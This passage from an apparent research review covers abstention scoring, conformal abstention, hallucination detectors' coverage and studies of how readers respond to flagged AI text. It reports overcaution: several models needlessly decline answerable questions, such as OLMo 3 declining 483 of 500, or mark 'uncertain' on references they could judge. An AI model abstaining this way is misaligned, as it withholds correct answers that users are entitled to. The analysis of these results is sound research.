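Answering has a positive expected score, and so is better than abstaining, exactly when the model's confidence *q* is greater than the target *t*. The penalty for an error is 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The preprint misprints the second figure as 2.) The scoring is a form of Chow's rule. An abstention scores 1 point less than a right answer and an error scores 1/(1 − *t*) points less, so the model should answer when its chance of error is below 1 − *t*.

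The withholding rule in the example above improves the total score only if the target *t* is above about 0.80. At *t* = 0.75, answering everything scores 9,800 − 3 × 200 = 9,200 points, and withholding 610 answers lowers the total to 9,070. At *t* = 0.9, withholding the same answers raises the total from 8,000 to 8,590.

The scoring can also reverse a ranking of models. In the SimpleQA results described earlier, o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and GPT-5-thinking-mini 22%, so o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy despite making almost three times as many errors. With a penalty of 1 point per error, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4, both below the 0 that a model would score by declining every question.

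### Conformal abstention

Conformal abstention chooses a threshold that limits the rate of wrong answers, and it works even if the confidence scores are not calibrated probabilities. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, apply it to question answering in four steps:

1. Collect a calibration set of *n* questions with known answers, from the same source as the questions the system will face.
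2. Have the model answer each question several times. The confidence score of an answer is the number of other samples that agree with it, according to a language model. The system gives the answer with the highest score, or abstains if that score is below the threshold.
3. For each possible threshold, count the questions *W* that the system would answer wrongly. Abstentions do not count as errors.
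4. Choose the lowest threshold at which (*W* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is no higher than the target error rate α.

With 999 calibration questions and a target of 1%, the threshold can allow at most nine wrong answers. The calculation adds one error in case the system gets the next question wrong. With fewer than 99 calibration questions, even a threshold with no errors would miss the 1% target, so the system would have to abstain every time. A target of 0.1% needs at least 999 questions.

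The method guarantees that the chance of a wrong answer to a new question is at most α, averaged over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. An unlucky calibration set can still produce a threshold that is too low. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also describe methods that limit this risk but need a larger safety margin. For 95% confidence with 1,000 questions, a simple version needs a margin of 3.9 percentage points, compared with about 0.1 points in step 4, which would rule out a 1% target.

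The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, not as a share of the answers given. If α is 1% and the system answers only 20% of questions, up to 5% of its answers can be wrong. The guarantee also doesn't limit needless abstention, which means withholding answers that would have been correct, so a system that never answers meets every target.

The system's usefulness therefore still depends on its confidence scores. *Pause and Reflect* (2026), which applies the same method to step-by-step reasoning, derives an improvement in the accuracy of the answers given only when the threshold removes a larger share of wrong answers than of correct ones. A newer method in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) did better than the alternatives its developers tested, but only 75.0% of the answers it gave were correct on average across six datasets.

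The guarantee also requires the calibration questions and the new question to be *exchangeable*, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely. Drawing them all at random from the same pool satisfies this. Suppose 90% of calibration questions are easy and 10% are hard, and at the chosen threshold the system wrongly answers 0.5% of the easy questions and 5% of the hard ones. The overall rate is 0.95%, within a 1% target. If half of users' questions become hard, the rate rises to 2.75%, even with the same model and threshold. The guarantee also covers only the average rate, so even before that shift, the system wrongly answered 5% of hard questions.

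Moon observed the effect of such a shift with a related method. Each model judged whether its own answer was correct, software converted this judgement into a probability using labelled questions, and the system answered only if the probability exceeded *t*. With labels from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the system answered 29% of questions from another set, PopQA, at *t* = 0.75 and scored worse than if it had never answered. When the two sets were swapped, the system abstained too often.

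### How well models abstain

Frontier models from 2025 gave many wrong answers that a simple check could have stopped. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. In the check, the model answers each question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they don't, the system abstains. The shares of wrong answers below are derived from the published scores.

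| Model | Right, without → with check | Wrong, without → with check | Right answers lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.3 |

The check's trade-off looks favorable here because SimpleQA is difficult and errors are common. For Gemini 3 Pro, it removed about 68% of wrong answers and 14% of right ones. If only 2% of answers were wrong, the same percentages would mean losing about ten right answers for each error avoided. The model would probably contradict itself less often on easier questions, so the actual loss could be smaller.

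The researchers also told the models the scoring rule. All four abstained more as the penalty for errors rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, each model without the check scored below zero, so it would have done better by never answering.

Small open models respond much more to the wording of the prompt than to the threshold it states. Moon tested 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, stating a threshold *t* in the prompt. At *t* = 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. With that line included, the abstention rate fell by 0.8 percentage points when *t* rose from 0.5 to 0.9, although it should have increased.

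Much of this abstention was needless. At *t* = 0.5, the released version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions, although it was right on 32% of those when told always to answer. The model's judgements of its own answers gave some indication of which were right. Without that information, declining them all would have made sense. Across the 12 versions, models given the added line answered 7% of questions, and 82% of those answers were correct. When software instead applied the threshold to the models' recalibrated judgements, they answered 46% of questions, with 71% correct, and scored higher. This comparison favours the software because Moon calibrated it on labels from the test questions.

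Training a model to follow a stated threshold had mixed results. Moon trained OLMo 3 on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, although a lower threshold should produce more answers. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but this rose to more than 93% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt. Developers who need a particular threshold have more control if they apply it in software outside the model, although the calibration must match the questions.

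Some tests cannot detect needless abstention. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about invented species and allowed them to reply "NA". They did so in 66% of cases and made up an answer in 33.6%. The rate of made-up answers ranged from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama-3.2-3B. Since none of the species exists, a model that always replied "NA" would have had a perfect score.

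*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) also used answerable questions. When instructed to abstain if evidence was missing, the older models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never answered when they should have abstained, but they also declined 10% of the answerable questions. If 2% of a chatbot's answers were wrong and it declined 10% of the questions it would have answered correctly, it would lose about five correct answers for each error avoided, even if it withheld every wrong answer.

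### When a detector should return "uncertain"

A detector that can pass a text to a person has three choices. Let *r* now be the cost of that person's check, and assume the check always gives the right verdict. Using the costs of a false positive c_F and a miss c_M from the previous section, the detector should:

- pass the text if *p* is below *r*/c_M
- flag it if *p* is above 1 − *r*/c_F
- return "uncertain" if *p* is between the two.

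Suppose a false positive has a loss of 2, a miss 10 and a check 1. The detector should then pass texts whose probability of containing a hallucination is below 10%, flag those above 50%, and mark the rest "uncertain" for the person to check. Without the option of a check, the single threshold would be about 17%. Let c_F and c_M be the losses from a false positive and a miss. If the loss from a check exceeds c_F × c_M/(c_F + c_M), about 1.7 in this example, the two thresholds cross and "uncertain" is never the best verdict. An "uncertain" verdict is also redundant if someone checks every flag anyway, because both verdicts then lead to the same action.

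Abstaining on low-confidence cases helps only if errors are more common among them. Kim and colleagues tested this with their reference checkers by excluding the 10% of references each model was least confident about. The false positive rate fell from 15.4% to 9.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 16.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It hardly changed for GPT-5.4 (22.8% to 22.2%) or DeepSeek-V3.2 (70.2% to 69.9%), whose confidence predicted their errors less well.

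"Uncertain" can also mean different things. A language model returns it when its confidence is low, while bibtex-updater returns it when the databases hold no matching record or a search fails. If a search failed, repeating it may settle the case without human review.

### Why coverage must be reported

A detector can look better than it is if researchers leave its "uncertain" verdicts out of the score. On the main HALLMARK test set, bibtex-updater was uncertain about 154 of 1,119 references, so its coverage was 86%. Kim and colleagues scored it in three ways. The last column adds the precision at a 2% base rate.

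| Treatment of "uncertain" | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision at 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 99.2% | 5.6% | 27% |
| Counted as valid | 82.0% | 5.1% | 25% |
| Counted as a flag | 98.7% | 14.0% | 13% |

Leaving out the uncertain references makes the tool appear to miss almost no hallucinations. These rates imply that roughly 100 of the uncertain references were hallucinations, and a user who treated "uncertain" as a pass would miss them all. Treating it as a flag catches most of them but nearly triples the false positive rate. The first row covers only the references the tool did not mark uncertain, so a user also needs to know how many uncertain ones are left to check.

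Kim and colleagues found a more extreme case when they tried to stop models from flagging recent papers. They added to the prompt that the model's training data had a cutoff date and that the model should answer "uncertain" if a paper might be newer or if it could not confidently recall the paper. The false positive rates below exclude uncertain verdicts.

| Model | False positive rate on recent papers, without → with note | "Uncertain" on recent references, with note | "Uncertain" on older references, with note |
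|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.9% → 0% | 94.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.9% → 0% | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.5% → 47.0% | 19.2% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.6% → 9.7% | 48.9% | 8.7% |

The two rates of 0% are weak evidence of accuracy. Of 448 recent references, GPT-5.1 judged about 25 and Qwen3-235B only one. Even if all 25 were real papers, finding no false positives among them would be compatible with a true false-positive rate above 10%. Both models also abstained on more than half of the older references, many of which they could have judged.

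To prevent such misreadings, Kim and colleagues publish each detector's coverage along with a second score that counts every uncertain verdict as a flag. By the second score, a detector that abstained on everything would have a false positive rate of 100% instead of appearing perfect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only one of the four models to abstain mainly on recent references while halving its false positive rate, but it still left nearly half of those references for a person to check.

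## What do readers do with flagged text?

Readers are less likely to accept flagged text, but they often reject correct text along with the errors. Flags improved judgement most clearly when readers could settle the doubt with a quick check. In most of the experiments, between a third and two thirds of the material was wrong. Current chatbots make far fewer errors, so the results are hard to apply to them.

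Researchers need to measure how often readers accept both correct and wrong answers to find out whether flags improve judgement. Suppose readers accept 60% of each without flags. If flags cut both figures to 40%, readers have become more cautious but are no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. If flags cut only the figure for wrong answers, their judgement has improved.

### Highlighted words and a plain disclaimer

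Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruited 400 people online to answer two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. Participants chose an answer, read advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, and then answered again. The researchers made the advice wrong half the time. They paid a small bonus for right answers, told participants not to look anything up, and did not let them ask the model follow-up questions.

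Each participant saw one of four kinds of advice. The first was plain text. The second always ended with the same reminder to verify the information. The third highlighted words to which GPT-4o had given a low probability, using red for probabilities below about 37% and pink for those between 37% and 61%. The fourth gave reasons for an answer without stating it, so readers had to work out the answer themselves.

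Bo and colleagues counted only the roughly 87% of cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice, because reliance can't be measured when the two already match. They measured how often people switched to good advice and how often they resisted bad advice. They also divided the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice. A ratio of 1 means people followed both equally often, and a higher ratio means they were better at telling good advice from bad.

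| Advice | Followed good advice | Resisted bad advice | Followed bad advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 66% | 44% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer implied, not stated | 58% | 63% | 37% | 1.54 |

Highlighting raised resistance to bad advice from 44% to 62%, a statistically significant change. Use of good advice fell from 66% to 52%, but neither this fall nor the improvement in the ratio was significant. The simplest interpretation is that highlighting made people follow less advice, both good and bad.

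The highlights may have carried little information about which advice was wrong. A low probability means a word was hard to predict, which is weak evidence about whether an argument is sound. The researchers also didn't tell participants how the software chose which words to highlight. In this group, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one.

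The disclaimer was the only version that raised the ratio significantly. Its wording never changed, so participants could not use it to tell which advice was wrong, and any gain must have come from their reading more carefully. The result is fragile, though. Its p-value was 0.04, and Bo and colleagues made 36 comparisons with plain advice across their two tasks, of which one or two would look significant by chance even if nothing had any effect.

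The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio in the second task, where participants estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. Highlighting made people reluctant to adopt an estimate in full. When the advice was better than their own guess, they adopted it almost unchanged in 30% of cases, compared with 47% for plain advice. But highlighting made no difference to the use of good advice, and hardly any to the use of bad advice, if following advice means moving more than halfway towards it. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups in either task.

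### Colours that prompt a check

Highlighting worked much better in an older experiment where participants could ask again. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) gave 120 people a search tool built on GPT-3, a now-obsolete model from 2020. Participants chose which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. The tool was mostly right in the first two tasks, but in the third its first answer often gave a cargo space that was far too small. One group saw plain text. A second saw measurements in red if GPT-3 had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the remaining measurements in green.

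In the third task, 26% of people who saw plain text chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red only and 58% of those who saw both colours. All three groups were highly accurate in the first two tasks, so the colours did more than make people less likely to accept the text.

The gain came mainly from extra queries. Some participants began by asking for the full comparison in one query. Of those who saw colours, 5 of 24 asked a meaningful follow-up question in the second task, when the answer was right, and 15 of 31 did so in the third. Of those who saw plain text, only 2 of 19 followed up in either task.

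The experiment's design made the flags more likely to help. The researchers gave the tool the true measurements for every query except the first one in the third task, so a second query would normally correct the error. The tool also showed few correct measurements in red, so participants wasted little effort on false positives. Participants in the LSAT experiment could not resolve a doubt with a second query, which may explain part of the difference, although the tasks and models also differed.

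Colours can also raise stated trust without any evidence of better judgement. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2024) showed 104 employees of a technology company an answer about Beyoncé's film roles, next to a Wikipedia paragraph they were to treat as correct. The researchers had deliberately made about half of the answer wrong. Some versions coloured all of the text from red to green, others highlighted only the parts with a factuality score below 0.5, and others printed the scores as numbers.

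Participants preferred the version with every phrase coloured. They found it easier to judge the answer's accuracy in that version than in plain text, and they trusted the system more. Since everyone rated the same half-wrong answer, the experiment can't show whether they would have trusted a correct answer more than a wrong one. The plain version always came first, so the order could explain some of the increase. Do and colleagues collected ratings but didn't measure whether anyone would have used the answer.

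### Warnings in words

A general warning can improve judgement slightly even if it appears on every answer. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Fakes of Varying Shades* by showing 419 people 18 answers each from GPT-3.5, an older model. Six answers were correct, six contained a minor hallucination and six a major one. For a question about the colour of the Sun seen from space, the correct answer was white, the minor hallucination was pale violet, and the major one was neon green with a story about secretive space agencies. About half the participants saw a warning with each answer that it might contain inaccurate information.

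Participants rated accuracy from 1 to 5:

| Group | Correct answers | Minor hallucinations | Major hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| Warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered the ratings of hallucinations but left those of correct answers unchanged, so people became slightly better at telling them apart. By the researchers' count, participants recognised 32% of minor hallucinations with the warning and 25% without it. For major hallucinations, the figures were 57% and 48%. The warning had no significant effect on how often people liked or shared hallucinations.

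General warnings can make readers doubt correct text. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) describes research on news headlines in which a general warning also lowered belief in true stories. In that research, labels on specific false stories reduced belief in those stories more than the general warning did.

Zhu, Chang and Kuik (2025), in *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI*, compared general and specific warnings on generated text in a study of only 18 participants. They took an American history quiz with answers from a system that retrieved passages from a textbook. Of the 18 answers, six were correct, six had subtle errors or biased wording, and six had errors meant to be obvious. One group saw no warning, another saw the standard reminder that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and the third saw a warning tailored to the problem. The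 table shows how often participants answered correctly.

| Warning | Correct answers shown | Subtle errors shown | Obvious errors shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 64% | 56% |
| Standard | 97% | 81% | 69% |
| Tailored | 100% | 89% | 81% |

Both warnings helped people spot errors, and neither led them to reject many correct answers. The percentages are consistent with six people per group each judging six answers of each kind. Each figure would then be based on 36 judgements, and one participant could shift it by up to 17 points.

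The tailored warnings also described real faults, whereas a detector with false positives would sometimes warn about faults that don't exist. Zhu and colleagues did not test this, but research on news hints at the possible effect. According to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), Hameleers and Marquart found that misinformation labels placed maliciously on authentic content can make it less credible.

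### Evidence beside the answer

Unlike a warning, evidence can give readers a reason to believe an answer as well as a reason to doubt it. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed each of 560 people nine answers, six of them with hallucinations, from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. One group saw only the answers, another also saw three Google results for each question, and a third ran its own searches.

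Both groups with search results rated hallucinations as less accurate than the group without search results did. Only the people who searched for themselves also rated correct answers as more accurate. However, they had to upload a screenshot of each search, and readers may not search if they don't have to.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which clickable sources made participants rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. Explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. However, they relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, a sign of error they could notice without a flag.

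### Professional translators and near-ideal highlights

Poor results might reflect poor detectors. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *QE4PE* by giving professional translators highlights based on other professionals' corrections. The translators revised machine translations of social media posts and biomedical abstracts from English into Italian or Dutch. The highlights marked any kind of translation error, not only hallucinations.

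The study involved 42 professionals, but only 24 took part in the comparison, three for each kind of highlight in each language. Six others had corrected the texts beforehand, and 12 judged the results. The comparison had four conditions:

- no highlights
- highlights based on the translation model's own uncertainty
- highlights from a detector trained on errors that people had marked
- near-ideal highlights on text that at least two of three professionals had changed

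The near-ideal highlights led to more edits in Italian but fewer in Dutch. The figures below are shares of characters.

| Highlights | Text edited, Italian | Text edited, Dutch | Highlighted text edited, Italian | Highlighted text edited, Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 14% | – | – |
| Model's uncertainty | 13% | 11% | 25% | 20% |
| Trained detector | 16% | 9% | 28% | 24% |
| Near-ideal | 12% | 10% | 37% | 26% |

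Sarti and colleagues tested whether the highlights marked real problems or merely prompted changes by comparing them with the edits of translators who hadn't seen them. Without highlights, the Italian translators edited 18% of the text that the near-ideal highlights marked, three times the 6% expected for random highlights. Those who saw the highlights edited 37% of it. The highlights therefore marked text that needed attention, but they may also have prompted extra edits. The Dutch translators edited almost the same share without highlights (28%) as with them (26%).

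No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster. Two thirds of those who had used highlights worked more slowly with them than without on biomedical abstracts, some taking twice as long. The same proportion worked faster with them on social media posts, some at up to three times the speed. Sarti and colleagues suggest that highlighted medical terms led translators to check terminology, while errors of style in the posts were quick to fix.

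Highlights made little difference to overall quality. Most revised translations scored close to the maximum in all four conditions, although social media posts revised without highlights seemed slightly worse. Highlights helped more clearly with 13 serious errors that the researchers had planted, such as reversed numbers and negated statements. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these errors than translators without them. Only the highlights based on the model's uncertainty marked all 13 in both languages.

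Even near-ideal highlights brought only modest gains, probably because professional translators already corrected most errors without help and could not rely on unmarked text being correct. Some reported that after noticing unmarked errors, they ignored the highlights and checked every sentence.

Several translators also complained about false positives, calling the highlights "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Even text that two of three colleagues had changed may have been acceptable, because translators differ in their preferences. The low percentages in the table make this problem look worse than it is, though, since a translator who corrects only the ending of a highlighted word leaves most of its characters unchanged. Most participants said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, even though results on the planted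 errors were better. Each group had three translators, so individual habits could explain many of the differences.

### What readers infer from text without a flag

Flags on some text can change how people read the rest. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* describes research on news headlines in which labelling some false stories as "disputed" or "false" reduced belief in those stories and willingness to share them. Both rose for false stories without a label. Researchers call this the *implied truth effect* and attribute it to readers assuming that unlabelled stories have passed a fact check. Labelling some verified stories as true reduced the effect.

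Zhang and colleagues warn that when SpanUQ, their detector for short spans of text, highlights part of an answer, readers may assume that software has checked the rest. They did not test this on readers, but they point out that the risk is greatest for errors a model repeats every time, because SpanUQ gives those errors low scores.

Their results show how many errors unflagged text can contain. Human annotators judged that 18.6% of the spans written by Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, were wrong. If the detector flagged the most uncertain fifth of the spans, 10.5% of the rest would still be wrong. Out of 1,000 spans, the 200 flagged ones would contain about 102 errors and the 800 unflagged ones about 84. A reader who assumed that unflagged spans had been verified would therefore accept 45% of the errors.

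*QE4PE* offers some indirect evidence from generated text. Dutch translators who worked without highlights edited about 11% of the text that the near-ideal highlights left unmarked, while those who saw those highlights edited only about 6% of it. The drop was similar with the other two kinds of highlight, which would fit with translators paying less attention to unmarked text. However, the groups consisted of different people, and the Italian translators edited more of the unmarked text when they had highlights.

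Readers are right to trust unflagged text a little more. If 2% of answers are hallucinations and a detector catches 80% of them with a 5% false positive rate, only 0.4% of the unflagged answers are wrong. But a detector can do harm if it misses many hallucinations and readers stop checking unflagged text. Suppose readers find 40% of hallucinations on their own, and a detector with a strict threshold flags 35% of all hallucinations. If readers confirm every flagged hallucination and check the rest as carefully as before, they will find 61%. If they stop checking unflagged text, they will find only 35%, fewer than without the detector.

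This makes strict thresholds more harmful than the simple cost rule accounts for, because the extra misses end up in unflagged text, where readers may be least careful. Calculating the added harm requires measuring how much less readers check the text themselves.

Highlights that mark supporting facts instead of errors carry a related risk. *HoT* (2025) describes a method for making a model tag the facts behind its answer, and raises the concern that these highlights may fool people into accepting wrong answers.

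### How many errors participants saw

Researchers chose or planted most of the errors in these experiments, and they used a lot of them:

| Experiment | Share of material with errors |
|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues, LSAT advice | 50% of advice |
| Spatharioti and colleagues, colours | 1 of 3 tasks, by design |
| Do and colleagues, colours | about half of the single answer |
| Nahar and colleagues, general warning | 12 of 18 answers (67%) |
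| Nahar and colleagues, web searches | 6 of 9 answers (67%) |
| Zhu and colleagues, tailored warning | 12 of 18 answers (67%) |

By comparison, 5.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's answers in OpenAI's test contained a major factual error. *QE4PE* is harder to compare because it does not count wrong answers, but its researchers also chose documents that would contain enough errors to study.

So many answers in these experiments are wrong that flags are correct more often than they would be in use. The detector in the earlier example had a precision of 25% at a 2% base rate, but its precision would rise to 94% if half of all answers were wrong. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, a warning that an answer may be inaccurate was correct for two thirds of the answers. The experiments therefore can't show how people respond when three of every four flags are wrong.

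They can also make general caution look useful. In the LSAT experiment, highlighting made people 18 percentage points less likely to follow bad advice and 14 points less likely to follow good advice. If the same changes held for 1,000 cases in which a person disagreed with the advice, and the advice was wrong in only 20 of them, highlighting would stop people from following about 4 pieces of bad advice and 137 pieces of good advice. If both mistakes were equally harmful, highlighting would do more good than harm only if more than about 44% of the disputed advice was wrong.

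This calculation is only an illustration. The 14-point fall may be partly due to chance, and people might follow advice more readily from a model they know is usually right. A detector with few false positives would also highlight much less of the good advice. But the example shows why an experiment in which half the advice is wrong can't settle whether highlighting helps users of a more accurate model.

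The errors may also be unrepresentative. Nahar and colleagues prompted models to invent false answers, and some of these, such as a neon green Sun, are easier to doubt than a wrong date or dosage. People may need more help with subtle errors, but may also find it harder to tell whether those flags are right.

Most participants also had little time to learn how reliable the flags were. Half of those in Bo and colleagues' experiment finished within about ten minutes, and the typical session in *Fakes of Varying Shades* lasted about 16 minutes. Bo and colleagues caution that their disclaimer may lose its effect as users learn to ignore unfounded warnings. Research on alarms in other fields has described the same problem.

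Like detector benchmarks, these experiments need many answers when the base rate is low. At 2%, a person who reads 18 answers has only a 30% chance of seeing a hallucination. A realistic experiment is still possible, though. If 419 people each read 18 answers, as in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, they would see about 150 hallucinations among 7,542 answers. With the detector from the precision example, they would also see about 120 correct flags and 370 false ones, enough to measure how readers treat correct text that has been flagged.

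## Do false positives wear down users' trust?

Frequent false alarms often make people slower to act on later alarms, but several studies found no such effect. Most of this evidence comes from drivers, pilots and other people who work with alarms. The largest experiment on chatbots showed each participant only one answer, so it can't measure how repeated false flags affect trust.

### Trust in the detector, trust in the model and attention to flags

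If a detector flags a correct drug dose in a chatbot's answer, readers who believe the flag may lose trust in the answer and in the model that wrote it. Those who look up the dose and find it correct may instead lose trust in the detector, and perhaps think better of the model. After many false flags, readers may also stop noticing or checking them, regardless of how much they say they trust either system in a questionnaire.

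Stated trust is an imperfect guide to behaviour. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), the correlation between people's trust in an automated adviser and how often they followed its advice was 0.45, so differences in trust accounted for only about 20% of the variation. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* recommends directly studying how people respond to alarms, because factors other than trust can cause the same behaviour.

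### Low confidence on a correct answer

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, ran the experiment that comes closest to testing false positives on generated text. They showed 5,151 American adults, all regular users of AI, a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about either snake plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong. For example, the wrong plant advice was to water the plant every day and put it in direct sunlight.

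About 4,100 participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence. Depending on the group, the sign was a short label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent speech bubble, or a sentence in the answer combined with source icons. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right. Low confidence on a correct answer resembles a false positive, and high confidence on a wrong answer resembles a miss.

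Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot on scales from 1 to 5. The next screen showed whether the answer was correct, and they rated their trust again.

Before learning whether the answers were correct, people rated the accuracy of low-confidence answers at 3.62 on average and high-confidence answers at 3.77. The difference was about the same for correct and wrong answers. A false positive that gives a correct answer low confidence therefore makes it slightly less believable, at least until the reader learns it is correct.

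The truth then had a much larger effect on trust than the confidence label:

| Group | Average change in trust after learning the truth |
|---|---|
| Answer was correct | +0.45 |
| Answer was wrong | −1.42 |
| Chatbot had shown high confidence | −0.57 |
| Chatbot had shown low confidence | −0.41 |

Trust in the chatbot didn't drop on average when answers proved correct, although Warren and colleagues conclude that high confidence in a wrong answer led to a more extreme drop in trust than low confidence in a correct one. They show the results for each combination of label and correctness only in a chart, but their test statistics allow a rough estimate. If the groups were about equal in size, trust rose by between 0.35 and 0.55 points after a correct answer, even when it was labelled low confidence, which is the closest equivalent to a false positive.

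The comparison also mixes the effect of the label with the effect of the answer being right or wrong. In a fairer comparison, the label made more difference to trust when the answer was wrong than when it was right. This effect was statistically significant (p = 0.025) but tiny. It explained about 0.1% of the variation in trust changes that other factors left unexplained, compared with 46% for correctness. Part of it may also be because people who saw high confidence had more trust to lose.

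Warren and colleagues found a similar preference in interviews with eight other people. They mostly considered low confidence in a correct answer confusing but acceptable, and high confidence in a wrong answer a serious fault. One said they would "probably not use AI again" after such an error. The interviewees were reacting to imagined cases, though, and people may be more forgiving in practice. In the researchers' survey of 1,000 regular AI users, 81% had noticed inaccurate answers in the past 30 days and were still using chatbots, but the survey left out anyone who had given them up.

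The experiment measured trust in the chatbot, not in the confidence label, so it doesn't show whether people would have taken the next label less seriously. Participants also all learned the truth from an authoritative screen. Users of a real product usually have to find out for themselves that a flag is false, and until they do, it may just make them doubt the answer.

### False flags can make a good model look worse

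Readers who believe false flags will overestimate how often the model hallucinates. In the earlier example, 2% of answers contained hallucinations, but the detector flagged 6.5%. A reader who believed every flag would think the model hallucinated more than three times as often as it did.

How much this would lower trust is uncertain, because people react very differently to hallucinations. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with ChatGPT. Of those who used language models, 68% said they had come across hallucinations. When asked how hallucinations affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a small fall and 31% a large one.

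These are people's own accounts, not measurements before and after an error. Some participants seem to have lost trust during the survey, when Ryser and colleagues showed them an example of a hallucination. One wrote that it made them feel insecure about every answer AI had ever given them. Even a false flag could have the same effect on someone who didn't know about hallucinations. Others said their trust depended on the stakes, so they might ignore a flag on a shopping question but take one on a medical question seriously.

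### The cry-wolf effect

Researchers call it the *cry-wolf effect* when people start to ignore warnings after repeated false alarms, like the villagers in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Breznitz (1984), in *Cry Wolf*, examined the effect in a series of experiments, first on simple threats and then on how people protect themselves, including under time pressure. The concern is still common in disaster planning. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that when a hazard has many false alarms, warnings about it become less effective over time at prompting people to act in advance.

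Readers have to check a flagged answer to learn that the flag was false, whereas everyone can see when a forecast storm doesn't come. Readers who never check can't tell false flags from correct ones, so they may keep believing a poor detector, or dismiss a good one because its flags seem implausible.

The base rate causes the same problem for other alarms as for hallucination detectors. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) calculated that most collision alarms in cars could be false even with a sensitive, accurate detector, because collisions are rare. They add that experience with other technologies shows drivers dislike false warnings. Their analysis explains why a cry-wolf effect might occur, but they didn't test how drivers would respond.

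*System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) tested how the precision of a detector's warnings affects people's responses to them. Participants had to follow a moving target on a screen while the detector occasionally warned of danger. They earned bonuses for accurate tracking and for responding quickly to warnings, and lost money for mistakes.

People responded quickly to warnings when precision was high and mostly slowly when it was low. At intermediate precision, response times split into a fast group and a slow group, so people seem to have either reacted at once or put the warning off.

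Getty and colleagues found that the participants' strategies were close to the best possible for the bonuses and penalties on offer. Interrupting the tracking task for a warning that was probably false would have cost them money. Although this looks like a cry-wolf effect, people may respond slowly because they have judged the alarm correctly, not because they are tired of it or feel let down.

The same reasoning applies to flagged text, which is worth checking only if the harm this is likely to prevent outweighs the effort. A reader who ignores flags on film recommendations but checks flagged claims about medicines may be using the detector sensibly.

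To show that false positives wear down trust, researchers would have to find that people respond to flags less than the detector's precision justifies, or less and less while its precision stays the same. Slow responses to a detector with low precision aren't enough, because they may be a sensible reaction to it. Raising the precision should restore the attention of readers who are reacting sensibly, but readers who have stopped looking at flags may not notice the improvement.

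### Alert fatigue

*Alert fatigue* is a decline in people's attention to alerts after they have seen too many. The term is common in hospitals, where software warns staff about drug interactions and monitors sound alarms beside patients. Alert fatigue overlaps with the cry-wolf effect, but correct alerts can also cause it if they are frequent or tell people what they already know.

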